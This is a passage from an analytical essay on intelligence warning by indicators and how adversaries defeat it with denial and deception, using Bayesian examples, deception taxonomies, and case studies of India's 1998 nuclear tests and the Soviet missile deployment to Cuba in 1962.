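# Denial and deception as obstacles to warning by indicators

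## How warning by indicators works and how it can be defeated

Intelligence services use warning by indicators to guard against surprise. Analysts list in advance what an adversary would have to do before a hostile act, usually a military attack, and then watch for those things. Each item on the list is an indicator, an observable sign that should appear if the adversary is preparing the act. When enough indicators appear, the analysts issue a warning, which is a judgment that the act is likely, given to a decision-maker in time to respond.

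An adversary who knows that someone is watching can respond with denial or deception. Denial keeps true evidence from the watcher's collectors, which are satellites, listening posts, agents and readers of foreign newspapers. Deception gives the collectors evidence that leads the watcher to a wrong conclusion, and this evidence can be false or a careful selection of true facts. Warning by indicators grew out of the early Cold War, and governments later took up related problems such as arms-treaty violations and terrorism. Anyone trying to tell from outside whether a state or a company was secretly building advanced AI would face the same difficulty.

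### From a list of signs to a warning

Indicator lists date from the late 1940s. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning in the US Department of Defense for thirty years, traces them in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) to Cold War scares such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when small, informal groups of American analysts began to list activities that might come before a war. Analysts use a military list to answer questions that sound simple, such as whether the adversary is mobilizing, has moved units from their home bases to forward positions, is requisitioning transport for its army, or has imposed unusual secrecy. Grabo keeps the word "indication" for evidence that a listed activity is actually happening, and she treats that evidence as a symptom rather than proof.

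Political signs are weaker indicators than military ones. An army cannot invade without moving troops and supplies, but, as Grabo points out, a government must take few political steps before it attacks. The steps it may choose to take, such as threats or a change in diplomacy, are ambiguous and easy to stage. Most observers read the German-Soviet pact of August 1939 as a sign of war, which began about a week later. Japan's leaders in 1941, by contrast, avoided any political move that might have pointed to Hawaii.

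North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 took the American agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks an interagency Watch Committee, which lasted 25 years, was meeting regularly to review warning signs. The major agencies also set up centers where watch officers read incoming reports around the clock. Very few specialists in warning supported this work. The National Indications Center, directed by Euan Davis, drafted material for the committee's weekly report. In *Deception*, a paper for a 1972 Joint Chiefs of Staff seminar, Davis and Grabo counted nine analysts at the center and three or four people at each of the big agencies. Most of the substance came from experts on some country or weapon who "may not necessarily know much about indications analysis, still less about deception."

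Grabo describes warning as a series of reports and estimates that grow firmer as signs accumulate, often over weeks or months, rather than an alarm that goes off at a set number of signs. Strategic warning comes early enough for a government to move forces or negotiate, while tactical warning comes when the attack is under way or about to start. In either case the decision-maker has to believe the warning; in Grabo's phrase, "he must know that he has been warned." How likely an attack must look before anyone acts depends on what is at stake. Grabo thinks that even a 10% estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have led the US Navy to disperse its fleet.

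### What one sign is worth

In an invented example, Arvia, a coastal state, claims two islands, East and West, that belong to its neighbor Belland. Belland's analysts put the chance that Arvia is preparing a landing at 10%. One indicator on their list is landing craft gathering at Arvia's main port. They judge that they would see this in 80% of real preparations, and in 10% of periods when Arvia is not preparing a landing, because the craft also come in for repairs or training.

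Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds:

*odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of seeing the sign if the threat is real ÷ chance of seeing it if the threat is not real)*

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. The ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8, so seeing the landing craft changes the odds to 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or 47%. If the port stays empty, the ratio is instead 20 ÷ 90, using the chances of *not* seeing the craft, and the probability drops to about 2%. The indicator is therefore useful whether or not it appears.

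Suppose that Arvia's navy learns to move the craft at night and under cover, so that Belland would see them in only 20% of real preparations. Seeing them now has a ratio of 2 and raises the probability to 18%. Not seeing them has a ratio of 80 ÷ 90, which leaves the probability at 9%, almost where it began.

Faked signs raise the denominator of the ratio, which is the probability of seeing a sign when no attack is planned. If Arvia parades landing craft through the port whenever it has no plan to attack, and Belland sees them in 60% of those periods, the ratio for a sighting falls from 8 to 1.3.

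| Arvia's behavior | Sign seen in real preparations | Sign seen in innocent periods | Probability of attack if seen | Probability if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Hides the craft | 20% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Parades the craft | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| Does both | 20% | 60% | 4% | 18% |

The last row is the worst for Belland, because an attack is now less likely when the port is full than when it is empty. All of these figures are for the case where Belland's analysts know what Arvia is doing. If they do not, they keep using the first row, so when they see an empty port they compute a 2% chance of attack when the right answer is 9% or 18%, and keep the troops at home.

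Several signs together should help, since the ratios of independent signs multiply. A second sign as good as the first, say fuel deliveries to the port, would bring the odds to 64 to 9, or 88%. But if both reports come from the same harbor clerk, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 47%. Grabo calls this false confirmation and describes it as a constant hazard in a crisis. A deceiver can exploit it, and may need to control only one clerk to produce what looks like two pieces of evidence.

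Silence can also be an indicator if the watcher has reason to expect signals. A fleet that stops transmitting keeps the content of its messages from its enemy, but the enemy can still notice that it has stopped. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied this kind of reasoning to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread.

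The main weakness of this calculation is the source of the 80% and 10% figures. Davis and Grabo listed the significant warning problems of the preceding years as the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Sino-Soviet border crisis of 1969, and said that hardly any analyst had worked on more than one. Nobody can estimate a rate of 80% from so few and such different cases. Davis and Grabo thought that training analysts in past crises mattered more than Bayes' rule, though they did not reject the rule. Grabo later valued it mainly as a discipline, because it makes analysts weigh each item separately, including the ones they would like to ignore. That seems the right use for it, since the structure of the calculation shows exactly where an adversary can interfere even though the numbers are uncertain.

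### Denial and deception

*The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) gives the definitions that American intelligence uses. James Bruce, who spent much of a CIA career on the subject, defines denial as any activity meant to impair or neutralize the collection of intelligence, by human or technical means. He defines deception as the manipulation of collection, analysis or public opinion by introducing information that is false, misleading or "true but tailored," to influence what analysts and their readers believe. *Strategic Denial and Deception* (Godson and Wirtz, 2000) defines deception more narrowly, as an effort to make an adversary believe something untrue. Bruce's definition covers more of the practice because it includes misleading with true information, as Arvia could do to Belland by publishing only its genuine repair schedules.

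The distinction between denial and deception helps a watcher choose a remedy. More collection, such as another satellite pass or another agent, is the natural answer to denial, but it may bring in more planted material when the adversary is using deception.

In practice, denial and deception come together. A cover story fails if the truth is also visible, so nearly every deception needs some denial to protect it, as Godson and Wirtz observe. The Soviet military used a single word, *maskirovka*, for the whole range of denial and deception. Bruce describes deep underground command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, that the Soviet Union disguised as research facilities. The disguise hid wartime headquarters from American analysts and showed them false laboratories, so it was both denial and deception.

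Godson and Wirtz also write that a large deception needs a coherent plan, knowledge of how the target sees the world, channels to carry the false evidence, and feedback on how the target is interpreting it. A channel here is any route by which evidence reaches the watcher, from satellite pictures to newspapers. Simple denial requires much less. Arvia can move its ships at night without knowing how Belland's generals think.

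### Six ways to hide and to show

J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley offer a finer classification in *Cheating* (1982). They divide all deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three forms of each, and draw examples from animals, football and conjuring as well as war. Whaley had earlier studied surprise in 168 twentieth-century battles.

| Form | What the deceiver does | An example from the book | What Arvia might do |
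|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Blends the real thing into its background | A Soviet submarine sailed from Murmansk to Cuba directly under a merchant ship, whose noise covered its own | Move landing craft among the night ferries |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Makes the real thing look like something else | Chinese forces entering the Korean War gave each unit the title of a smaller one | Paint landing craft as dredgers |
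| Dazzling (hiding) | Leaves the thing in view but confuses the observer about it | General Patton's staff sent movement orders to five "Third Armies," of which one was real | Send sailing orders to five flotillas, four of them imaginary |
| Mimicking (showing) | Copies some features of a real thing | At Liège in 1914 six German brigades wore the badges of five army corps and passed for 150,000 men | Have three boats near West transmit like a full fleet |
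| Inventing (showing) | Creates a false thing | British officers put false papers on a dead body that washed up in Spain | Let an agent "find" a forged plan for landing on West |
| Decoying (showing) | Draws attention away from the real thing | A quarterback looks left and runs right | Raid West an hour before landing on East |

The scheme is useful to analysts as a checklist. Asking how an adversary might mask, repackage or mimic a particular indicator will reveal weaknesses that a general worry about deception would miss. In terms of the likelihood ratio, masking and repackaging mostly lower the chance of seeing a sign when the threat is real, and the three kinds of showing mostly raise the chance of seeing it when there is no threat.

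The scheme is weaker as a theory because its categories overlap. A landing craft painted as a dredger is repackaged, but it also mimics a dredger. The book separates the two by purpose. An insect that looks like bark to escape birds is repackaging, while a mantis that looks like a stick to catch prey is mimicking. A watcher who does not know the purpose cannot apply that test. Rubber tanks appear under inventing, although they are useful only because they resemble real ones. *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Research Council review by a panel of American scientists, reported that Whaley had paired the three kinds of hiding with the three kinds of showing to make nine types, and had sorted an exhaustive list of magic tricks into them. It added that no one yet knew whether other judges would sort the tricks the same way.

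Whaley was inconsistent about how hiding and showing are related. *Cheating* holds that all showing involves hiding but that hiding almost never involves showing. Pappa and Dirie, in *Unlikely Bedfellows?* (2025), quote an unpublished 1974 manuscript in which Whaley takes the opposite view. A man who buries a bag of gold coins in his yard is hiding the gold, but he is also showing his neighbors a poor man's house. The older manuscript's view is more accurate for indicators. A watcher with a list of indicators reads an empty port as a sign of peace, so whoever empties the port has shown something. Pappa and Dirie also found that Bell and Whaley agreed that masking and mimicking work best, and that Whaley rated dazzling and decoying lowest. These rankings were the two men's opinions and were not based on measurements.

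### Confusing the target or convincing it

In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) sort deceptions by their effect on the target. Ambiguity deception leaves the target less sure which of several possibilities is true. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, for example, the Allies' Plan Bodyguard threatened Scandinavia, Italy, the Balkans and several parts of France at once, which helped to keep German divisions in Norway and the Balkans. Misleading deception makes the target confident of one falsehood, as when Germany persuaded Stalin in 1941 that it would issue an ultimatum before any attack.

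A simple game shows why mere confusion is useful to an attacker. Belland has two islands to defend and one brigade, which is enough to hold one of them. Arvia picks an island to attack, and the landing succeeds only if the brigade is on the other one. If either side chose predictably, the other would learn the pattern and exploit it. Each side therefore does best to choose at random with equal chances, as in the game of matching pennies, and Arvia succeeds half the time.

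If Arvia also threatens a third target, a port on Belland's mainland, Belland has one brigade to cover three places. Arvia will attack wherever the brigade is least likely to be, and since the three chances add up to 1, the smallest cannot be more than 1/3. Belland's best policy is therefore to guard each place a third of the time, and Arvia's chance of success rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A fourth target would raise it to 3/4, so each new threat adds less than the one before.

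Arvia does not need to be able to attack the port. If Belland believes that it can, and guards the port a third of the time, each island is still open two times in three. If Belland finds out that Arvia's ships cannot reach the port, the odds of an island being open return to even.

Misleading deception can gain Arvia more than vague threats can, because a landing on East cannot fail if Belland is sure of West. But if Belland would see through a failed story and send the brigade to East, Arvia does better with three vague threats unless the story has more than a two-in-three chance of success. If a failed story would only leave Belland unsure, Arvia loses little by trying. In the cases Daniel and Herbig studied, deceptions that changed character along the way usually went from misleading to confusing, which fits their finding that planners most often set out to mislead.

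For the same reason, Daniel and Herbig treat the two types of deception as ends of a scale. Just before the Normandy landings, German commanders were fairly sure that the main blow would fall at Calais, but they kept troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg. Daniel and Herbig place that deception about three-quarters of the way toward the misleading end. The classification depends on the target's state of mind, which an outsider can usually establish only afterward.

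William Reese, writing in the same volume, looks at deception from the defender's side. A commander hears that enemy tanks are massing in the east and has to decide whether to believe it. If meeting an expected attack is worth 1 to the defender, being surprised is worth −3, and ambushing a deceiver is worth 3, the attacker's best policy is to send true signals 60% of the time and false ones 40%. The defender then loses 0.6 on average, whereas it would gain 1 against an attacker who never lied. If the attacker also learns from feedback whether the defender believes a lie, and so can avoid the ambush, it can lie half the time and the defender's average loss grows to 1.

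Reese then lets the defender wait for more information. In the model, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the situation will become clear in time is better than even. Reese suspects that commanders overestimate that chance because acting at once means choosing between two unattractive guesses, and that this may help explain why battlefield deception succeeds so often. The payoffs are illustrative, and real commanders do not randomize. Still, unlike the likelihood ratio, the model accounts for an adversary who considers the watcher's reaction when choosing how often to lie.

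### What the adversary conceals

Whaley also sorted military deceptions by subject. Davis and Grabo list the subjects as intention (whether an attack is coming at all), time, place, strength and style (the form of the attack or the weapons used). Arvia could use deception on all five. It might call the gathering at the port a flood-relief exercise, propose talks for next month, generate heavy radio traffic opposite West, keep the barracks lights on after half the troops have left, and send commandos in fishing boats.

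Davis and Grabo consider intention far more important for warning than the rest. In their view, the worst disasters came when governments did not see that an attack was coming at all, as at Pearl Harbor or before the Chinese offensive in Korea in November 1950. A government that expects an attack can at least prepare, though preparation may not be enough. In 1944 the Germans knew that an invasion was coming, but the Allies still deceived them about where.

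The items overlap in practice. A proposal for talks conceals the time of an attack, and if Belland takes it as proof that Arvia prefers diplomacy, it also conceals the intention. Style matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because every indicator list assumes a particular style of attack. If Arvia's commandos go in fishing boats, the landing craft never gather, and the figure of 80% was wrong from the start. The list of items also fits attacks better than it fits long programs. A secret weapons project has no day or place of assault, and its owner has to conceal its existence, size and purpose.

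### Noise and self-deception

Many warnings fail without anyone deliberately causing the failure. In the classic study, *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the RAND Corporation historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere. In 1941 American agencies held many of the signals, but they were scattered among offices, slowed by bureaucracy or locked away for secrecy, and mixed with signs of a Japanese move south or into Siberia. The Washington Examiner's *A Slow Pearl Harbor* quotes Wohlstetter's remark that there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations." Much of that noise was true information about moves Japan might really have made.

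Noise lowers the likelihood ratio in the same way as a faked sign, by making the indicator common in innocent periods. Unlike an adversary, noise does not react to being watched. Landing craft will keep coming in for repairs at the same rate whatever Belland's analysts learn about them, and the analysts can find that rate from a few years of records. Arvia's navy can change ports if it learns which one Belland is watching.

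Watchers can also deceive themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Deception* defines this, at a minimum, as acquiring and keeping a false belief against the evidence because of some motive. The definition excludes errors that have no motive. An analyst who assumes that Arvia's leaders think as Belland's do, which Grabo calls mirror-imaging, may simply be mistaken. But if the analyst dismisses the landing craft because last month's published estimate said there was no danger, the motive is what Grabo calls "pride of previous position." Wohlstetter returned to self-deception in a 1979 essay, "The Pleasures of Self-Deception," on what she called slow Pearl Harbors, in contrast to the sudden shock of 1941.

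Whaley's scheme, as the National Research Council describes it, separates misperceptions that people bring on themselves from those that others cause, and divides the latter into deliberate deception and accidental misleading. Self-deception and deliberate deception overlap in actual cases because, as Grabo writes, the most successful deceptions use what the victim already believes and leave the victim to complete the deception. The remedies also conflict. An analyst who fears self-deception should give extra weight to a report that contradicts the accepted view, but an adversary who knows that view has reason to plant just such a report.

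## Concealing preparations from known sensors: India's nuclear tests of 1998

On 11 and 13 May 1998 India exploded five nuclear devices under the Thar Desert near Pokhran, in Rajasthan, in its first nuclear tests since 1974. American satellites had photographed the site for years, yet the United States government had no warning. In Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004), Strobe Talbott, who was deputy secretary of state at the time of the tests, recalls that the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau got the news from CNN. Talbott telephoned the deputy director of central intelligence for details, but the deputy director had not heard about the tests.

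To conceal its preparations, a state must first learn what the observer can see and when. It then moves the visible work to other hours or disguises it, tells few people, and offers an innocent explanation for whatever still shows. India managed the first step partly with help from the United States.

### What the protest of 1995 gave away

In late 1995 American analysts noticed preparations at Pokhran. According to declassified e-mails edited by Burr (2013), satellite photographs showed cables of the kind that carry measurements out of a test shaft, a mound of earth for filling the shaft, trucks, and many people. The pictures were hard to interpret, and one e-mail described the scene as "clear as mud." The cables seemed to change shape from day to day, perhaps because the camera angle had changed.

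On 10 December the State Department ordered an urgent protest. Ambassador Frank Wisner showed a satellite photograph of the site to A.N. Varma, principal secretary to Prime Minister Narasimha Rao, and warned that a test would backfire on India. The New York Times reported the preparations on 15 December. President Clinton telephoned Rao, and no test followed. Burr places Wisner's meeting before the article, while Scroll.in places it a few days after. Either way, Indian officials knew by the end of the month that satellites had detected the preparations. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark 2021) reports that the imagery showed them which movements of vehicles and equipment had revealed the work at the site.

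In May 1996, Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became prime minister for less than two weeks. He authorized a nuclear test almost at once but called it off when his government was about to fall. Fair reports in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (2005) that American intelligence noticed extra activity at the test site but missed that scientists had already put at least one nuclear device down a shaft.

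### Hiding the work in 1998

Vajpayee returned to office on 19 March 1998 and decided on a test about three weeks later. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), the scientists needed thirty days to prepare, which pointed to 10 May. But India's president, who did not know of the plan, was due to be abroad until 10 May, and a test during his tour would have embarrassed him. An earlier date was no better, because the daughter of Rajagopala Chidambaram, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, was to marry on 27 April, and his absence from the wedding would have made people wonder. The planners chose 11 May.

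The satellites' timetable was not secret, because amateurs had tracked them for decades with little more than binoculars and stopwatches. A week after the first tests, Thomson (1998) used public orbital data in *India evaded sypsats?* to work out when three photographic and two radar satellites had passed over Pokhran. Most days had two gaps of three to eight hours between passes, one in the early morning and one in the afternoon. The explosions on 11 May came in the middle of the afternoon gap.

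That coincidence is only weak evidence of deliberate timing. Gaps of this length took up nearly half of the days Thomson examined, so a test at a random hour had almost an even chance of falling in one, and the likelihood ratio in favor of deliberate timing is only about 2. The gaps were more useful for hiding the work beforehand, since seismographs would register the explosion anyway. Engineers sealed the last two shafts at 4:00 and 7:30 that morning, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's chronology, and by Thomson's figures none of the five satellites passed between about 4:00 and 9:40.

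Dust may also have helped hide the preparations. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress that India had deliberately chosen a season of sandstorms. This is hard to reconcile with the date, which followed from a thirty-day schedule, a presidential tour and a wedding. Dust also does not stop radar satellites from imaging the ground.

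At the site, the army's 58 Engineer Regiment did much of its work at night. Each dawn the crews parked the heavy machines where they had stood the day before, so that one day's photograph would match the next. They shaped heaps of sand like the dunes around them, buried the cables, and put desert plants back on top. Scientists wore army uniform, though Aviation & Defence Universe's *SHAKTI 98* adds that they kept their sports shoes because they could not get used to the boots. These measures match the signs analysts had listed in 1995 (cables, earth, vehicles, people) almost one for one. The crews did not have to hide the biggest job, digging the two deep shafts. K. Santhanam, who directed the site preparations, later said the army had dug them in 1981–82, according to Swarajya's *A phenomenal Pokhran mission from site selection to shaft sinking*.

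Very few people knew of the decision to test. The Nuclear Weapon Archive does not include even the defense minister, George Fernandes, among them. This secrecy protected the plan from spies and made India's assurances more convincing, because some of the officials who gave them probably believed them. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said on ABC News (1998) that the people promising a strategic review before any test "didn't know the decision was made." Vajpayee did know when he appointed a task force on 10 April to begin that review, and when he told Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, days later that there was no need to worry. The State Department afterwards counted twenty recent high-level contacts in which Indian officials had said that no test was imminent.

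The activity that was still visible at Pokhran had an innocent explanation, since the site was a military range with an engineer regiment on it. It had also been busy since 1995. Fair argues that the constant activity made the small increase in 1998 hard to see. Faked landing craft would have the same effect for Arvia, although much of the activity at Pokhran was real.

### Which stories hold up

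American officials confirmed within weeks that India had avoided the signs it knew about and had told few people. The details of night work, parking and buried cables come mostly from Indian participants and journalists. They fit the photographs, which had shown only routine activity, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* One exception is the camouflage netting over a shaft. The Nuclear Weapon Archive points out that if the shaft was dug in the early 1980s, it had presumably lain uncovered for almost two decades, and a sudden net would have drawn attention.

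The best-known story has weaker evidence behind it. It holds that India staged a diversion at Chandipur, a missile range on the east coast more than a thousand miles from Pokhran, by making preparations for a small anti-aircraft missile look like a launch of the Agni ballistic missile. Clark presents this as fact and says that satellites reportedly turned to Chandipur, leaving little or no coverage of the nuclear site. But the admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA said that he would not give the report "too much credence." Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), summarizing American newspapers, says that a satellite photographed bulldozers at Pokhran on 8 May, so coverage there had not stopped. Officials also told Fair that India's missiles had worried them more than its nuclear devices for some time, which would explain American attention to missile ranges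 without a diversion. India may have tried one, but there is little sign that it had any effect.

Retellings have added to the story. Clark says that the engineers used code names such as "White House" and "Taj Mahal" to fool anyone listening to their radios, citing a 2018 article about a feature film. The shafts did have those names, but the Nuclear Weapon Archive, which recorded them in 2001, does not mention that purpose.

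### Concealment or neglect

Tenet gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. The report stayed classified, but the CIA (1998) released the transcript of a press conference at which Jeremiah described its findings. When a reporter asked how much this was an American failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah said "about equal."

Jeremiah saw "an effective denial activity" by India. U.S. agencies regularly assigned one analyst to the task, left much of the imagery "on the cutting room floor," and did not coordinate their collection well. Jeremiah mainly criticized the assumptions of analysts and policymakers. They expected the BJP to drop its campaign promises in office, as they thought a Western party would, and could not see why India would give up the economic benefits of good relations. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998),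 a Congressional Research Service report, reached much the same view. It noted that the agencies had checked Pokhran regularly but not constantly, and that an expensive satellite program is easier to justify than the analysts needed to interpret its images.

It is easy to argue from public documents that the warning failure was due to neglect. The BJP's manifesto promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons." On 2 April Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, wrote to Clinton that India was pressing ahead. Yet a CIA paper of 13 April on the new government barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. Richelson (2006) obtained that paper, and his *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* also includes a review of the failure to foresee India's 1974 test, which blamed the low priority of the target and poor communication among agencies.

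Some of these signs were weaker evidence than they now seem. Jeremiah remarked that Pakistan had been warning of an Indian test "since about 1974," and Best notes that every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option. A sign that appears every year has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Vajpayee's conduct in 1996 was much better evidence, because he had ordered a test within days of taking office and only the fall of his government had stopped it.

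The last satellite pictures, taken at about midnight on Sunday, Washington time, six hours before the explosions, showed clear evidence of test preparations. That fits Thomson's timetable, in which the first pass after the early-morning gap began a few minutes after midnight. CBS News reported that the responsible analysts were off duty until Monday morning. According to Rediff's summary, one analyst saw a picture of fences coming down shortly after 3 a.m., but experienced officers did not arrive to review it until nearly five hours later, when the test was over.

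Understaffing and concealment explain different parts of the failure. With better staffing, analysts would have read the pictures from the last few hours before the tests took place, and perhaps those of the bulldozers on 8 May, but this would have given the government at most three days' warning. Concealment mattered earlier, when a warning would have left time for diplomacy. Jeremiah later had ten analysts study the imagery for five days. With hindsight, they could piece together hints that something might be going on, but similar activity had gone on at the site through the 1990s.

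Analysts also reasoned poorly, which more staff would not have fixed. The Federation of American Scientists (1998) argued that they should have judged it more likely both that India would test and that it would try to hide the test. After 1995 a quiet site, like Arvia's empty port, was poor evidence that nothing was happening. American officials seem to have taken images of routine activity as support for India's assurances, although India now knew how to make the site look routine.

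Pakistan's tests later that month suggest how much attention matters. Albright, Gay and Pabian found that Pakistan too had tried to hide its preparations from overhead view. But on the day of the first tests, the Pentagon's spokesman said that the United States had monitored them "very, very closely" (Nautilus Institute, *Pentagon Spokesman Daily Briefing May 28*, 1998). The comparison is imperfect because after 11 May everyone expected Pakistan to respond and knew roughly when.

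### The price of acting on a warning

Intelligence is useful to a government only if it sometimes acts on it, but acting on a warning reveals to the adversary that the government knew about its preparations. If the government also shows its evidence, the adversary learns which signs gave the preparations away and will hide them next time, making those signs less useful for future warnings.

To put numbers on the trade-off, suppose Belland has photographed Arvia's landing craft, and showing Arvia the picture has a 50% chance of stopping the landing. After seeing it, Arvia hides its craft, and Belland's chance of seeing the next preparations falls from 80% to 20%. Suppose also that Arvia will certainly try again, and that Belland can stop a landing only by confronting Arvia with evidence.

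| Belland's choice | Chance of stopping this landing | Chance of stopping the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the picture now | 50% | 10% (half of 20%) |
| Keeps it secret | 0% | 40% (half of 80%) |

If the two landings would do equal harm, Belland should show the picture, since it gains 50 points now and loses 30 later. Keeping it secret is better only if the next landing would do more than 1.7 times as much harm (50 ÷ 30). That threshold is higher if a second attempt is doubtful. If Belland could stop this landing without the picture, it should keep the picture secret.

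Jeremiah thought the disclosures, by the ambassador and in the press, had hurt the United States "a little bit," but he considered this a reasonable trade because acting on the intelligence had probably averted a test in 1995 and 1996. He also doubted that any warning would have stopped India in 1998, and many of the officials Fair interviewed agreed. If they were right, the lost warning was worth less than the outcry in Congress suggested, though it still had some value. Fair points out that Washington had no plan for what to do after an Indian test, and it might have used a few weeks' notice to try to persuade Pakistan not to follow.

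The benefit of the 1995 protest is also uncertain. A State Department analysis of January 1996, which Burr reproduces, judged that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare a test without authorizing one, and Burr concludes that Rao did this. If so, the test may not have gone ahead even without the protest, and using the photograph may have achieved very little.

A government can reveal less about its sources by protesting without showing imagery. The adversary then has to guess whether the information came from a satellite, an intercept or an agent. But such a protest is easier to deny. Clark writes that before Wisner produced the imagery, Indian officials asked him why the Americans thought a test was coming. Governments also can't always control what is disclosed. In 1995 the State Department wanted to keep the matter out of the newspapers, but the story appeared within a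 week of its telegram.

A government that has shown its evidence at least knows which indicator it has compromised, which it does not know when a spy has betrayed one. It can stop treating a quiet test site as reassuring and look for other signs, as Jeremiah recommended. India's planners had recognized one such sign themselves when they worked around the Chidambaram wedding.

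## Deception that confirms existing beliefs: Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

American analysts in 1998 did not expect India to test nuclear weapons, so India only had to avoid giving them a reason to change their minds. It is easier to maintain a belief that a target already holds than to create a new one, a rule that writers on deception call Magruder's principle. The name comes from John Magruder, a Confederate general who held Yorktown, Virginia, in April 1862 with about 13,000 men against a much larger Union army. Magruder marched the same troops in and out of view so that they looked like reinforcements. The Union commander, George McClellan, already thought that the enemy outnumbered him, and he began a siege that lasted a month.

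The secret Soviet shipment of nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962 is a good test of the principle because American agencies had written down their belief before the deception began.

### Why an existing belief is easy to protect

Part of Magruder's principle follows from Bayes' rule, so that part would hold even if analysts reasoned perfectly. Suppose Arvia will land on East and wants Belland to be 90% sure the landing will be on West, which is odds of 9 to 1. If Belland already thinks West is 80% likely (4 to 1), false evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 is enough. If Belland thinks West is only 20% likely (1 to 4), the ratio has to be 36, which is sixteen times as large.

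Real analysts make deception even easier, because people tend to read ambiguous evidence as fitting what they expect. An analyst who is sure the landing will be at West will see landing craft opposite East as a feint. People also keep their beliefs when contrary evidence arrives in small pieces. Suppose Belland's analysts give a landing at East a 5% chance, and then receive ten independent reports, each 1.5 times as likely if that landing is real. Together, the reports should raise the probability to 75%. Each report alone raises it only to 7%, and an analyst who explains each one away before reading the next will still be at 5% after the tenth.

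Both effects helped the Allies in June 1944. The Germans already believed that the main landing would come at Calais, and a plan called Fortitude South reinforced this belief with an imaginary army group in southeast England, supposedly commanded by General Patton. The Allies gave it dummy landing craft and radio traffic, and the British had German spies under their control report on it. When the real landing came in Normandy, German commanders could interpret it as a diversion to draw troops away from Calais, where they kept strong forces for weeks. The belief was not rigid, since Hitler himself had named Normandy as a likely landing place that spring. Still, reinforcing it took far less work than inventing a threat to Calais would have, and deceptions of this kind have a better record than those that try to change the target's mind.

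### Maskirovka as doctrine

The Soviet armed forces taught deception, or maskirovka, as a branch of military science. Maier (2016), in *A Little Masquerade*, describes four forms of it. Concealment hides troops and equipment. Simulation creates fake ones, and Soviet researchers found that a dummy site became much more convincing if a tenth of it was real. Demonstrations place real units where the enemy will see them and be misled, and disinformation spreads lies and half-truths. Planners have to keep the false picture plausible, maintain it for as long as the operation lasts, and avoid repeating a trick. They also have to keep it active, because an enemy will soon recognize dummy tanks that never move.

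The doctrine covers everything from high policy to the camouflage of a single gun, and Maier stresses that a government's deception fails if the soldiers on the ground do not keep to it. The doctrine also lets commanders lie to their own troops, which American doctrine rejects. Russian theorists have a related idea, "reflexive control," which is close to Magruder's principle. It means feeding adversaries information that plays on their preconceptions so that they freely choose what the deceiver wants.

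### Operation Anadyr

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided in the spring of 1962 to station nuclear missiles in Cuba. A year earlier the United States had backed a failed invasion of the island by Cuban exiles, and it was well ahead in long-range missiles, although Khrushchev had boasted otherwise. Kenneth Absher, who was a junior CIA analyst working on Cuba at the time, writes in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009) that the Soviet plan called for 24 medium-range and 16 intermediate-range missiles, plus half that number in reserve. These would double the number of Soviet missiles able to reach the American mainland.

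Khrushchev meant to announce the missiles in November, when it would be too late to stop them. Until then he had to hide them, because the US Navy could have blocked the ships, as Viktor Yesin points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013). Yesin went to Cuba as a lieutenant in a missile regiment and later became chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces.

Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that five officers did the planning at first, that a colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal so that no secretary would see it, and that couriers carried every message by hand. The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far northeast of Siberia, and told the troops that they were going somewhere cold. Many units received skis and felt boots. Missile engineers were told that they were taking rockets to an Arctic test site. One general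 still wondered why he had brought winter clothing when he reached Cuba. Yesin's unit got orders in June for an exercise at a "distant location" and learned the real destination more than a month later, while crossing the Atlantic.

The ships loaded at eight ports. Crews stowed most combat equipment below deck, left tractors and harvesters on top, and covered crated weapons with metal sheets to hide them from infrared cameras. Each captain learned that he was sailing to Cuba only when he opened a sealed envelope at a set point in the Atlantic, in front of a KGB officer. Soldiers spent almost the whole voyage of 18 to 20 days below deck, where the temperature could pass 120°F. The first medium-range missiles landed at the port of Mariel on 8 September. Convoys moved them inland at night, with escorts in Cuban uniform who gave orders only in Spanish.

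The deception did not hide the military buildup. By late August, American eavesdroppers had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in just over a month and noticed ships declaring less cargo than they could carry. Radio Moscow reported shipments of wheat, machine tools and fertilizer, but Absher recalls that nobody in his office believed it. Photographs soon showed anti-aircraft missile sites and missile-armed patrol boats.

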